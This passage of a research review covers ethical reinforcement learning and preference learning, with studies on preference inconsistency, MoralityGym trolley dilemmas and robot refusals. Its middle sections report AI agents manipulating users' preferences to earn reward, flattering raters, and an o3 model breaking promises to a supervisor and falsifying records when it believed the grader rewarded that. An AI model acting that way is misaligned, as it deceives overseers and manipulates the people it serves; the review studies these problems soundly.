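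They then fitted a separate model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person on different days agreed on 79.6 per cent of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. The method exaggerates how inconsistent people are, so the small gap between these figures is less alarming than it looks. When the researchers fitted models to an artificial participant who always followed fixed rules, agreement between sessions was still only 88.6 per cent. More than half of the apparent inconsistency could therefore come from fitting each model to so few answers. The models used to compare different people were also fitted to all of each person's sessions, which makes a model less erratic and so raises agreement.

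The instability is easiest to defend in close calls, where it is most common. If a person finds two options nearly equal, an agent that picks either one has hardly gone against that person's wishes. The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for varying answers in such cases. Boerstler and colleagues reply that the choice still matters to the patients, even if the participant may be indifferent. Close calls also matter for learning, because they show most precisely where a person draws the line. Algorithms that choose their own questions, such as MORAL, look for these comparisons. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the value of such methods depends on how much people's answers are likely to vary.

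Asking the same question again is a partial remedy. If a person favours one patient 86 per cent of the time and each answer is independent, the majority of three answers will match the usual choice 95 per cent of the time. If the person favours one patient only 55 per cent of the time, the majority will match just 57 per cent of the time. The agent should record such a close preference as a tie, which a hospital could settle by a rule such as time on the waiting list. Boerstler and colleagues consider a single survey adequate when the answer is clear or little is at stake, but not for policies about who gets a kidney. Their few participants lived mostly in the United States and had nothing at stake, so doctors or patients might be either more or less consistent than they were.

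### Bob and the conspiracy theories

An agent can also cause preferences to change, and it may earn more reward by doing so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this by adding the person's state of mind to the usual model of reinforcement learning. They write the reward as

R_θ(s, a, s′)

where s′ is the state that action a leads to from state s, and θ is everything about the person that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action can change θ as well as s, so the same event can be bad by a person's old preferences and good by their new ones.

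Their main example is a man called Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one has a reward of −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each further one is worth 100 to him. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and the agent acts ten times. Whether it should show him conspiracy theories depends on which Bob supplies the reward:

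| Whose preferences score each action | Show conspiracy theories ten times | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at that moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 0 |

A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time resembles the first row. Ordinary training on human feedback can resemble the last row, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why chatbots flatter people.

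Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences works only if those preferences are worth keeping. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his reward, the agent will keep him interested in conspiracy theories and try to win him back if he loses interest. Following a person's original preferences can also make them unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be miserable as one. An agent that follows his initial wishes will push him to become a poet and remain one.

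Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what the agent should maximise, and none of them works in every case. Having the agent maximise only the next moment's reward stops it from working towards Bob's conversion, but it also encourages clickbait, which earns reward immediately and reduces trust later. Under the most cautious definition, a policy is acceptable only if each possible version of the person likes it at least as much as having no agent. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is doing nothing.

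A better formula alone would not solve this problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe influence that seems welcome. A piano teacher's pupil, for example, might hate the first lesson and love the next nine, for the same total of 800. The rewards don't distinguish the teacher from the agent that converts Bob, so somebody has to judge which ways of changing a person are legitimate.

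### How much influence an agent has

Experiments with chatbots give some idea of how far such an agent could get. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot quietly argued against some users' opinions on universal basic income when the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, and the confidence interval reached down to zero. There was no clear sign that the effect grew over time. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 21 points. (On the study's three-question index of attitudes, the ratio was closer to ten to one.)

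The weak covert effect is reassuring about slow manipulation through passing remarks, but less so about reward, because the researchers told their chatbot to use a particular tactic, while an agent in training tries many and keeps whichever ones earn reward. Open argument can clearly change people's views. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found, in experiments covering 18,978 conversations, that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than championship debaters and professional canvassers. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing Bob's case. It found that language models allowed to lie substantially raised people's belief in conspiracy theories they had been unsure about. However, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence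 that this persuasive power has carried over from experiments into ordinary life.

Costello and colleagues also found that instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and that later corrections reversed the effect of its persuasion. A designer can therefore limit how an agent persuades Bob without first deciding what Bob ought to believe. This defence is only partial, because the agent could still persuade him with a selection of true facts.

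A fixed moral term avoids this incentive. If the agent on the walk to work always loses 10 points for hitting a passer-by, it gains nothing by persuading people that being hit is harmless, but it does gain if the penalty depends on how upset the passer-by says they are. An agent that learns preferences should therefore not earn reward for approval it has produced itself. It would help to use answers given before the agent had any influence, or to ask people who have never dealt with it, though both methods risk holding a user to views they have good reasons to abandon.

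### Pleasing the grader

Suppose one agent carries garbage to the bin whenever someone could get hurt, and another does so whenever the camera that scores its walks is on. If both always carry the garbage while the camera is running, they earn identical rewards, so training cannot favour the first over the second.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this difference in language models. They define reward-seeking as how much a model represents the process that scores it, the grader, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what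 the grader rewards and what the leaders want.

The researchers then gave a coding test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the test.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
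|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted, even when its leaders wanted the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify records, showed a similar pattern. On questions of coding style, where neither choice was right or wrong, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, though the trend was weak or uncertain on some tasks. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but it often failed for a model trained to please users.

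Any reward can produce this problem, whether it comes from human preferences, a formula, a survival model like the one for Rigley and colleagues' drone, or a language model acting as judge. The training run for o3, for example, was meant to improve its capabilities. But the agent must be capable enough to represent its grader, and a small table of Q-values for the walk to work has no entry for the person who wrote the reward. Using people as graders adds another danger, because an agent rewarded for a person's approval can change the person, as Bob's did.

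Adding more varied training situations may not help, because an agent gets the same score for correctly guessing what the grader wants as for doing the right thing for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues offer a way to detect this problem but leave fixing it to later work. A developer who trains on moral feedback should at least run such a test before treating a high score as evidence of good conduct.

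### Honesty as a habit

If good behaviour disappears when the grader's wishes change, one response is to train character instead of rewarding acts. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley draw on virtue ethics to argue that an agent's ethics should consist of dispositions, such as honesty, that persist when its incentives, partners or surroundings change. They think rules are brittle in unclear cases, and that a single reward hides moral trade-offs and encourages agents to game it.

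One of their suggested tools is a virtue prior, a simple policy that represents how a virtuous agent tends to act. Training then maximises

expected reward − λ·L

where L is the average squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the prior's, and λ sets how strongly the prior pulls. Suppose the prior is honest 90 per cent of the time, λ is 5 and the agent gains 1 extra point by lying. In a single choice between honesty and lying, the best policy is honest with probability 0.9 − 1/(2 × 5) = 0.8. If the gain from lying rises to 4, the figure falls to 0.5, and if it rises to 9, the agent always lies.

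The habit therefore survives a change of incentives only if λ is large enough, and choosing λ is similar to choosing the weight w on a moral reward. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that λ and the prior are hard to choose in complex settings. They also ask whether any such method can avoid turning ethics back into a single reward, and suggest that the answer may depend on the limits of reinforcement learning itself.

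Their proposal also depends on preferences and context. Somebody has to decide which prior counts as virtuous and choose the imperfect role models, including human demonstrations, that the agent is meant to learn from. In their proposed architecture, a filter first removes forbidden actions, and a "context router" then chooses between a policy based on virtue and one based on consequences. They would train the router to value its social reputation, which depends on what other people and agents approve of, so the training could reward flattery as easily as honesty.

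The proposal is a research plan without experiments, and its most useful part at present is its proposed test for agents. Ghasemi and Crowley want researchers to reverse an agent's incentives or replace its partners, then measure how much of its good conduct remains. The experiment on o3 comes close to such a test. A model with a settled habit of keeping promises would have broken them about equally often regardless of which party wanted honesty, but the late version's rates in the two cases differed by 78 percentage points.

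### Limits on what a user can choose

Of these objections, only the problem of pleasing the grader applies to every use of preferences in training, and it applies equally to rewards that ignore preferences. The kidney experiments count against relying on one answer to a hard question. Bob's case counts against rewarding an agent for approval it can manufacture, which is a serious restriction for an assistant that talks to the same person for years. The trumpeter's case counts against letting some people's wishes take away other people's protection.

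That last mistake is fairly easy to avoid. On the walk to work, a user in a hurry might set the weight on the moral reward at 0.1, and the agent would throw garbage at the passer-by. Requiring a moral return above −7 on every walk, whatever the user wants, rules that out. The user's weight still affects which of the remaining policies the agent follows, so the hurried user gets the littering policy and a more patient user with a weight of 0.3 gets the policy that uses the bin.

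Somebody has to set the limit of −7, and the passer-by has at least as strong a claim as the user to help set it. Preferences can again serve as evidence here, by showing which risks people in the street would accept from other people's machines. This fits the approach of Tan and colleagues, who would let an assistant promote its user's interests only within norms that protect everybody else. People can agree on such a limit more easily because they don't have to agree on how to rank every outcome.

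Protecting others does not resolve a conflict within one person. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. The ideal of a good assistant supports both refusing and ordering, because it puts her values ahead of her immediate requests but also respects her autonomy. The assistant could have asked at the start how she wanted to be able to change her mind, for example by repeating the request the next day. Carroll and colleagues' model can express such a wish only indirectly, and they suggest extending it so that a person's reward can also score changes in their own preferences.

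## How are these agents tested, and what have the tests shown?

After deciding how Alice's assistant should treat her fast-food order, a designer still has to find out whether the trained agent behaves that way and whether Alice likes living with it. Published tests mostly check the agent's behaviour, usually in a small simulated world that the agent's designers built.

### What a fair test needs

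If a team tests a new moral reward in an environment it built itself, its agent will almost certainly hurt fewer people than an agent trained only on the task, because the second agent had no reason to avoid hurting anyone. This comparison doesn't show whether the new reward works better than older ones, or whether it would work in an environment that someone else built.

Vishwanath and colleagues found such comparisons throughout the field. Teams rarely used one another's environments, and they generally compared ethical agents with agents that had no ethics. The public civility game appeared in four papers, all from the same team. Some environments had little to do with ethics, such as one in which a robot chef learned to cook meals its owner would like. The only games that several teams used were about sharing scarce resources fairly. Text games have since allowed some comparison between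 teams' methods. Mujtaba and colleagues could compare their steering method with an earlier team's artificial conscience because both used the MACHIAVELLI games.

Comparing an agent with a rival ethical method can expose weaknesses that a comparison with an amoral baseline would miss. In Dargasz's bridge world, the reason-based agent had 44 collisions, and ethical embedding avoided all of them. But ethical embedding did badly once people started falling into the water somewhere else, so a fair test also needs situations that were absent from training.

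A reward meant to reflect people's preferences requires people to supply them. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning, most of them not about ethics. Fewer than half tested their algorithms on anyone other than their own authors, and only 41 per cent of those included non-experts, so at most about one in five of all the studies did.

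As *B-Pref* (2021) explains, nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check whether an algorithm has recovered it. A simulated person chooses according to a known reward, so researchers can measure the error exactly and repeat the experiment quickly. *B-Pref* also simulates various kinds of irrationality, but real people can be irregular in ways a simulation leaves out. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), for example, eight people rated an agent's attempts, and some put only one attempt into certain rating classes.

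People's inconsistency also limits how accurately a model can predict their answers. On the hard kidney cases that Boerstler and colleagues used, participants gave their own usual answer about 86 per cent of the time, so even a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be wrong roughly one time in seven. A researcher who asks each question only once can't tell whether an accuracy of 79 per cent is mediocre or close to the limit.

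### Trolley problems with ranked norms

Rosen and colleagues built MoralityGym, with its 98 variations on the trolley problem, as a test that other teams could share. They score an agent against a list of norms ranked from most to least important, which they call a morality chain. Each norm gets a score M between 0 and 1 for how well the agent kept to it, averaged over 100 episodes by default. The overall score is

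(w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + w_kM_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

The lowest norm has a weight of 1. For every other norm, the formula adds 1 to the sum of the weights below it and divides the result by β, the smallest difference in a norm's score that should count. With β = 0.01 and two norms, the higher one has a weight of (1 + 1)/0.01 = 200. With three norms, the top weight is 20,200.

In the push-or-switch scenario, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, pull a lever that diverts the trolley towards three people, or push one bystander into its path. One norm prohibits harming someone by a personal act such as a push. The other is to minimise harm, and its score is 1 minus a fifth of the number of deaths. Applying the formula to each action gives these results for the two possible rankings:

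| Action | Deaths | Avoiding personal harm | Minimising harm | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising harm ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The weights keep the ranking. If avoiding personal harm ranks first, an agent that pushes the bystander in 1 per cent of episodes and pulls the lever in the rest scores 0.987, lower than an agent that lets all five people die every time. But the scores are hard to interpret. Two extra deaths lower the score by only 0.002, so someone who saw a score of 0.995 might think the agent had done almost everything right.

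Rosen and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and with methods from safe reinforcement learning, which tries to keep an agent within set limits. One PPO agent learned only from the task reward. Another had a fixed penalty of 50 times the moral cost, a number calculated from the chain. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the size of the penalty during training to keep the average cost under a limit, and CPO restricts each update of the policy for the same purpose. These are five of the 14 published combinations of scenario and chain, averaged over versions with people, animals and robots on the tracks:

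| Scenario and top-ranked norm | Random actions | Task reward only | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard switch, fewest people harmed | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| Switch7, fewest people harmed | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 |
| Push or switch, fewest people harmed | 0.249 | 0.163 | 0.037 | 0.873 | 0.946 |
| Push or switch, no personal harm to people | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 |
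| Push or switch with self-sacrifice, no personal harm to people | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |

PPO-Lagrangian did worse than random actions in 13 of the 14 combinations, and CPO did worse in two. Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing safe-learning methods often fail at moral dilemmas. Yet the simplest design, the fixed penalty, came first every time. It works like the moral term in the walk-to-work example. The agent's penalty came from the same chain that later scored it, so the result shows that an agent can learn a ranking once someone has turned it into a penalty. Tuning may also explain part of its lead, because the fixed-penalty agent and the safe-learning agents came from different software libraries with different settings.

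The scores on individual norms are more informative than the totals. The agent trained only on the task learned to protect itself, because the task reward deducts 100 if it comes to harm, but it scored poorly on protecting people. The fixed-penalty and CPO agents scored well on protecting people but accepted harm to themselves.

Rosen and colleagues wrote all four chains, citing research in psychology and philosophy for each. Every chain ranks harm to people above the corresponding harm to animals. Two rank avoiding personal harm above saving the greatest number. In the 42-country study, about half of respondents would have pushed the man off the footbridge, so they might well reverse those two norms. Reversing them raises the score for pushing the bystander from 0.004 to 0.796 even though the agent does the same thing, so a MoralityGym score means little unless readers know which chain was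 used.

Researchers can write new chains, so they could test agents against rankings collected from people, but the published baselines don't. A chain would still exclude some common moral views. It can't treat two norms as equally important, which Rosen and colleagues acknowledge, and its order stays the same however many people are on the track. No chain fits someone who would refuse to push one person to save five but would do it to save a thousand.

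### Ethical on average or in every episode

Because MoralityGym averages each norm over many episodes, an agent that always lets three people die gets the same harm score as one that lets five die half the time and one the rest of the time. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, studied what such averages hide. Their agents played Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and fights creatures. The researchers defined three dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule earns points:

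- **No Killing:** killing a harmless cow, bat or snail is a violation, though the agent can farm for food instead.
- **Sustainability:** each unit of wood beyond eight per episode is a violation.
- **Proportional Force:** killing a hostile creature more than five squares away is a violation.

They used a utility, a rule that turns an episode's totals into one number. With a budget of one violation, the utility is roughly the agent's points minus the number of violations, as long as there is no more than one. After a second violation, the points no longer count, and the utility is just minus the number of violations. Suppose two agents each play two episodes and score 34 points in both:

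| | Violations, episode 1 | Violations, episode 2 | Utility of the average episode | Average of the two utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| Agent B | 0 | 2 | 33 | (34 − 2)/2 = 16 |

Both agents average 34 points and one violation, so they get the same score if the utility is applied to those averages, u(E[G]), but different scores if it is applied to each episode before averaging, E[u(G)]. Here u is the utility, G is an episode's totals, and E is the average over episodes.

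To train an agent on the second quantity, Singh and colleagues made each step's reward equal to the change in utility since the previous step. An agent with 20 points and one kill has a utility of 19. If it kills again, its utility falls to −2, so the reward for that step is −21. The first kill lowers utility by only 1, less than the roughly 2.5 points it tends to bring in, so the agent has a reason to use its budget. The agent also has to observe its running totals, because the right action depends on whether it has already killed something.

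The researchers compared this per-episode method with fixed penalties, a weighted sum with five different weights, and an adaptive penalty like the one in PPO-Lagrangian. Some versions of the fixed penalties also ended the episode after one or more violations. The study took 183 training runs. They then scored every agent the same way, counting all its violations and never ending an episode early.

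On average points and average violations, the methods were indistinguishable. An agent with no moral training scored 37.1 points and killed a harmless creature in 95 per cent of No Killing episodes. Reducing violations almost to zero cost every method about 16 per cent of those points. Averages of this kind add up what happened at every step and ignore which episode each step belonged to, so they can't reveal whether violations cluster. The differences appeared when Singh and colleagues picked agents with similar scores and looked at the worst tenth of their episodes:

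| Training method | Average points | Episodes with any killing | Episodes with more than one | Average killings in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Adaptive penalty | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The figure of 1.04 is the average number of killings per episode in the worst tenth of episodes. The 0.4 per cent of episodes with two killings make up 4 per cent of that tenth, and the rest have one killing each. In a further experiment, a weighted-sum agent that observed the same running totals did not produce the same result, so the improvement seems to come from the objective.

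The comparison seems more likely to disadvantage the weighted-sum agent, although Singh and colleagues say it favours that agent because it scored slightly more points. Points and violations rise together in this game, so the higher score probably reflects a more permissive trade-off, and the weighted-sum agent did kill more often on average. The adaptive penalty is a fairer comparison. Against it, the per-episode agent had about nine fewer bad episodes in every thousand, but it killed something in more episodes. The per-episode agent's advantage was much larger on Sustainability, where the worst tenth averaged 1.14 violations, compared with 3.73 for the adaptive penalty, although one training run there collapsed.

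Whether it matters morally that harms are clustered in one episode depends on the harm. Singh and colleagues argue that good conduct in one episode doesn't restore a creature killed in another. That is true and is a reason to count every creature killed, but killing two in one episode is no worse for the creatures than killing one in each of two episodes. Wood is different, because cutting a lot in one place could destroy a forest that would have survived if the same amount of cutting had been spread over several places.

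The third dilemma tested very little, since even the agent with no moral training almost never attacked from a distance. Another problem is that the dilemma's rule uses only distance, so killing an archer who is shooting from six squares away counts as unprovoked, even though he is a threat.

Nobody outside the research team supplied preferences in this study. For one variant, Singh and colleagues fitted the utility to comparisons between pairs of episodes, but they acknowledge that they generated the answers with their own rule. The fitted utility was no better than the rule written out directly. On Proportional Force, no episode in the data had more than one violation, and at high scores the fitted utility rated episodes with three violations above those with one.

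### People as judges

Few tests involve human participants, and no published test seems to combine them with a shared environment, rival ethical methods and unfamiliar situations. Mbrice and colleagues trained their driving agent on the preferences of two people, and in the smart-grid experiment the only user was the system's designer. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, calls for more empirical studies with people.

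*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* tested its personal reward models with 30 people at a Canadian university. In the first of two experiments, 21 participants watched an agent gather apples on a grid where each of four agents owned an orchard, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. Participants used 12 different criteria, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and only one pair of people used the same set. In the second experiment, the other nine participants judged Moral Machine dilemmas, on which people agreed more.

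| Reward model | Accuracy on respect | Accuracy on car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, after a conversation about the person's values | 68% | 65% |
| Language model, without that conversation | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on one person's 30 answers | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's answers | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases. By this measure, the pooled model did no better than guessing, even though it had 21 times as much data as each personal model. This is direct evidence that one reward can fail a group of people, at least when they define the value differently. Pooling did almost no harm for the car dilemmas.

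The gain from conversation is harder to interpret, because it may come partly from the language model influencing the answers it then had to predict. The model suggested criteria that participants might have overlooked, and some changed their definition of respect as a result. Participants labelled the test cases only after this conversation. The researchers also tested only the reward models, and did not train an agent on them to see whether its owner would approve of its behaviour.

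*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) presents a questionnaire for measuring such approval, which asks how well an AI system matches a person's values. In the study, 601 people in the United States and Britain completed it after seeing one or more of six scenarios. In one scenario, a care robot enforces health goals set by the person who bought it, against the wishes of the person it looks after. Participants responded to videos and pictures of chats, so the results show how people perceive a system, not how a trained agent behaves over time.

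### Changing the situation on purpose

*MoralReason* trained a language model on some moral scenarios and tested it on others. On the new scenarios, its alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism. The score compares the theories with one another through a formula that can magnify small differences, so this rise does not mean 75.7 percentage points more correct choices. The new scenarios came from the same collection as the training ones, so they differed more in story than in type of situation. People helped to select the scenarios, but another language model determined which action each theory favoured.

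In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, to rate how a simulated robot responded to dangerous requests, such as carrying a crate above its rated capacity. On a seven-point scale, participants gave the robot an average trust rating of 2.84 when it obeyed, 6.11 when it refused with concern for people's safety, and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative.

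The researchers used these ratings to set how a simulated person's trust rises and falls. They then trained agents to obey, refuse, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. During training, the agents worked with four types of simulated partner, including a cautious one and a risk-seeking one. The test introduced three new types, along with changes such as noisier estimates of danger and partners who were slower to trust.

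| Training method | Unsafe obedience, familiar partners | Unsafe obedience, new partners and conditions | Trust, familiar partners | Trust, new partners and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 1.7% | 9.9% | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| PPO with a memory | 1.9% | 11.4% | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| PPO with a filter on unsafe actions | 1.3% | 8.3% | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| PPO with an adaptive penalty | 1.5% | 8.9% | 0.97 | 0.46 |

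Unsafe obedience, the share of risky commands that the agent obeyed and that then caused harm, rose about sixfold for every method, so good results with familiar partners were a poor guide to safety with new ones. Some test conditions also made obeying a risky command more likely to cause harm. That can explain only a small part of the increase, because in an earlier check an agent that always obeyed had already caused harm on 70.2 per cent of risky commands.

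The agents also refused much more often under the new conditions, so they became both less safe and less useful. Removing their ability to ask for clarification or propose an alternative raised the ordinary agent's rate of unsafe obedience further, to 12.5 per cent. However, Kuzmenko and Shvai programmed the robot so that asking a clarifying question halved the uncertainty in its estimate of danger, and their 54 participants never rated a robot that asked one.
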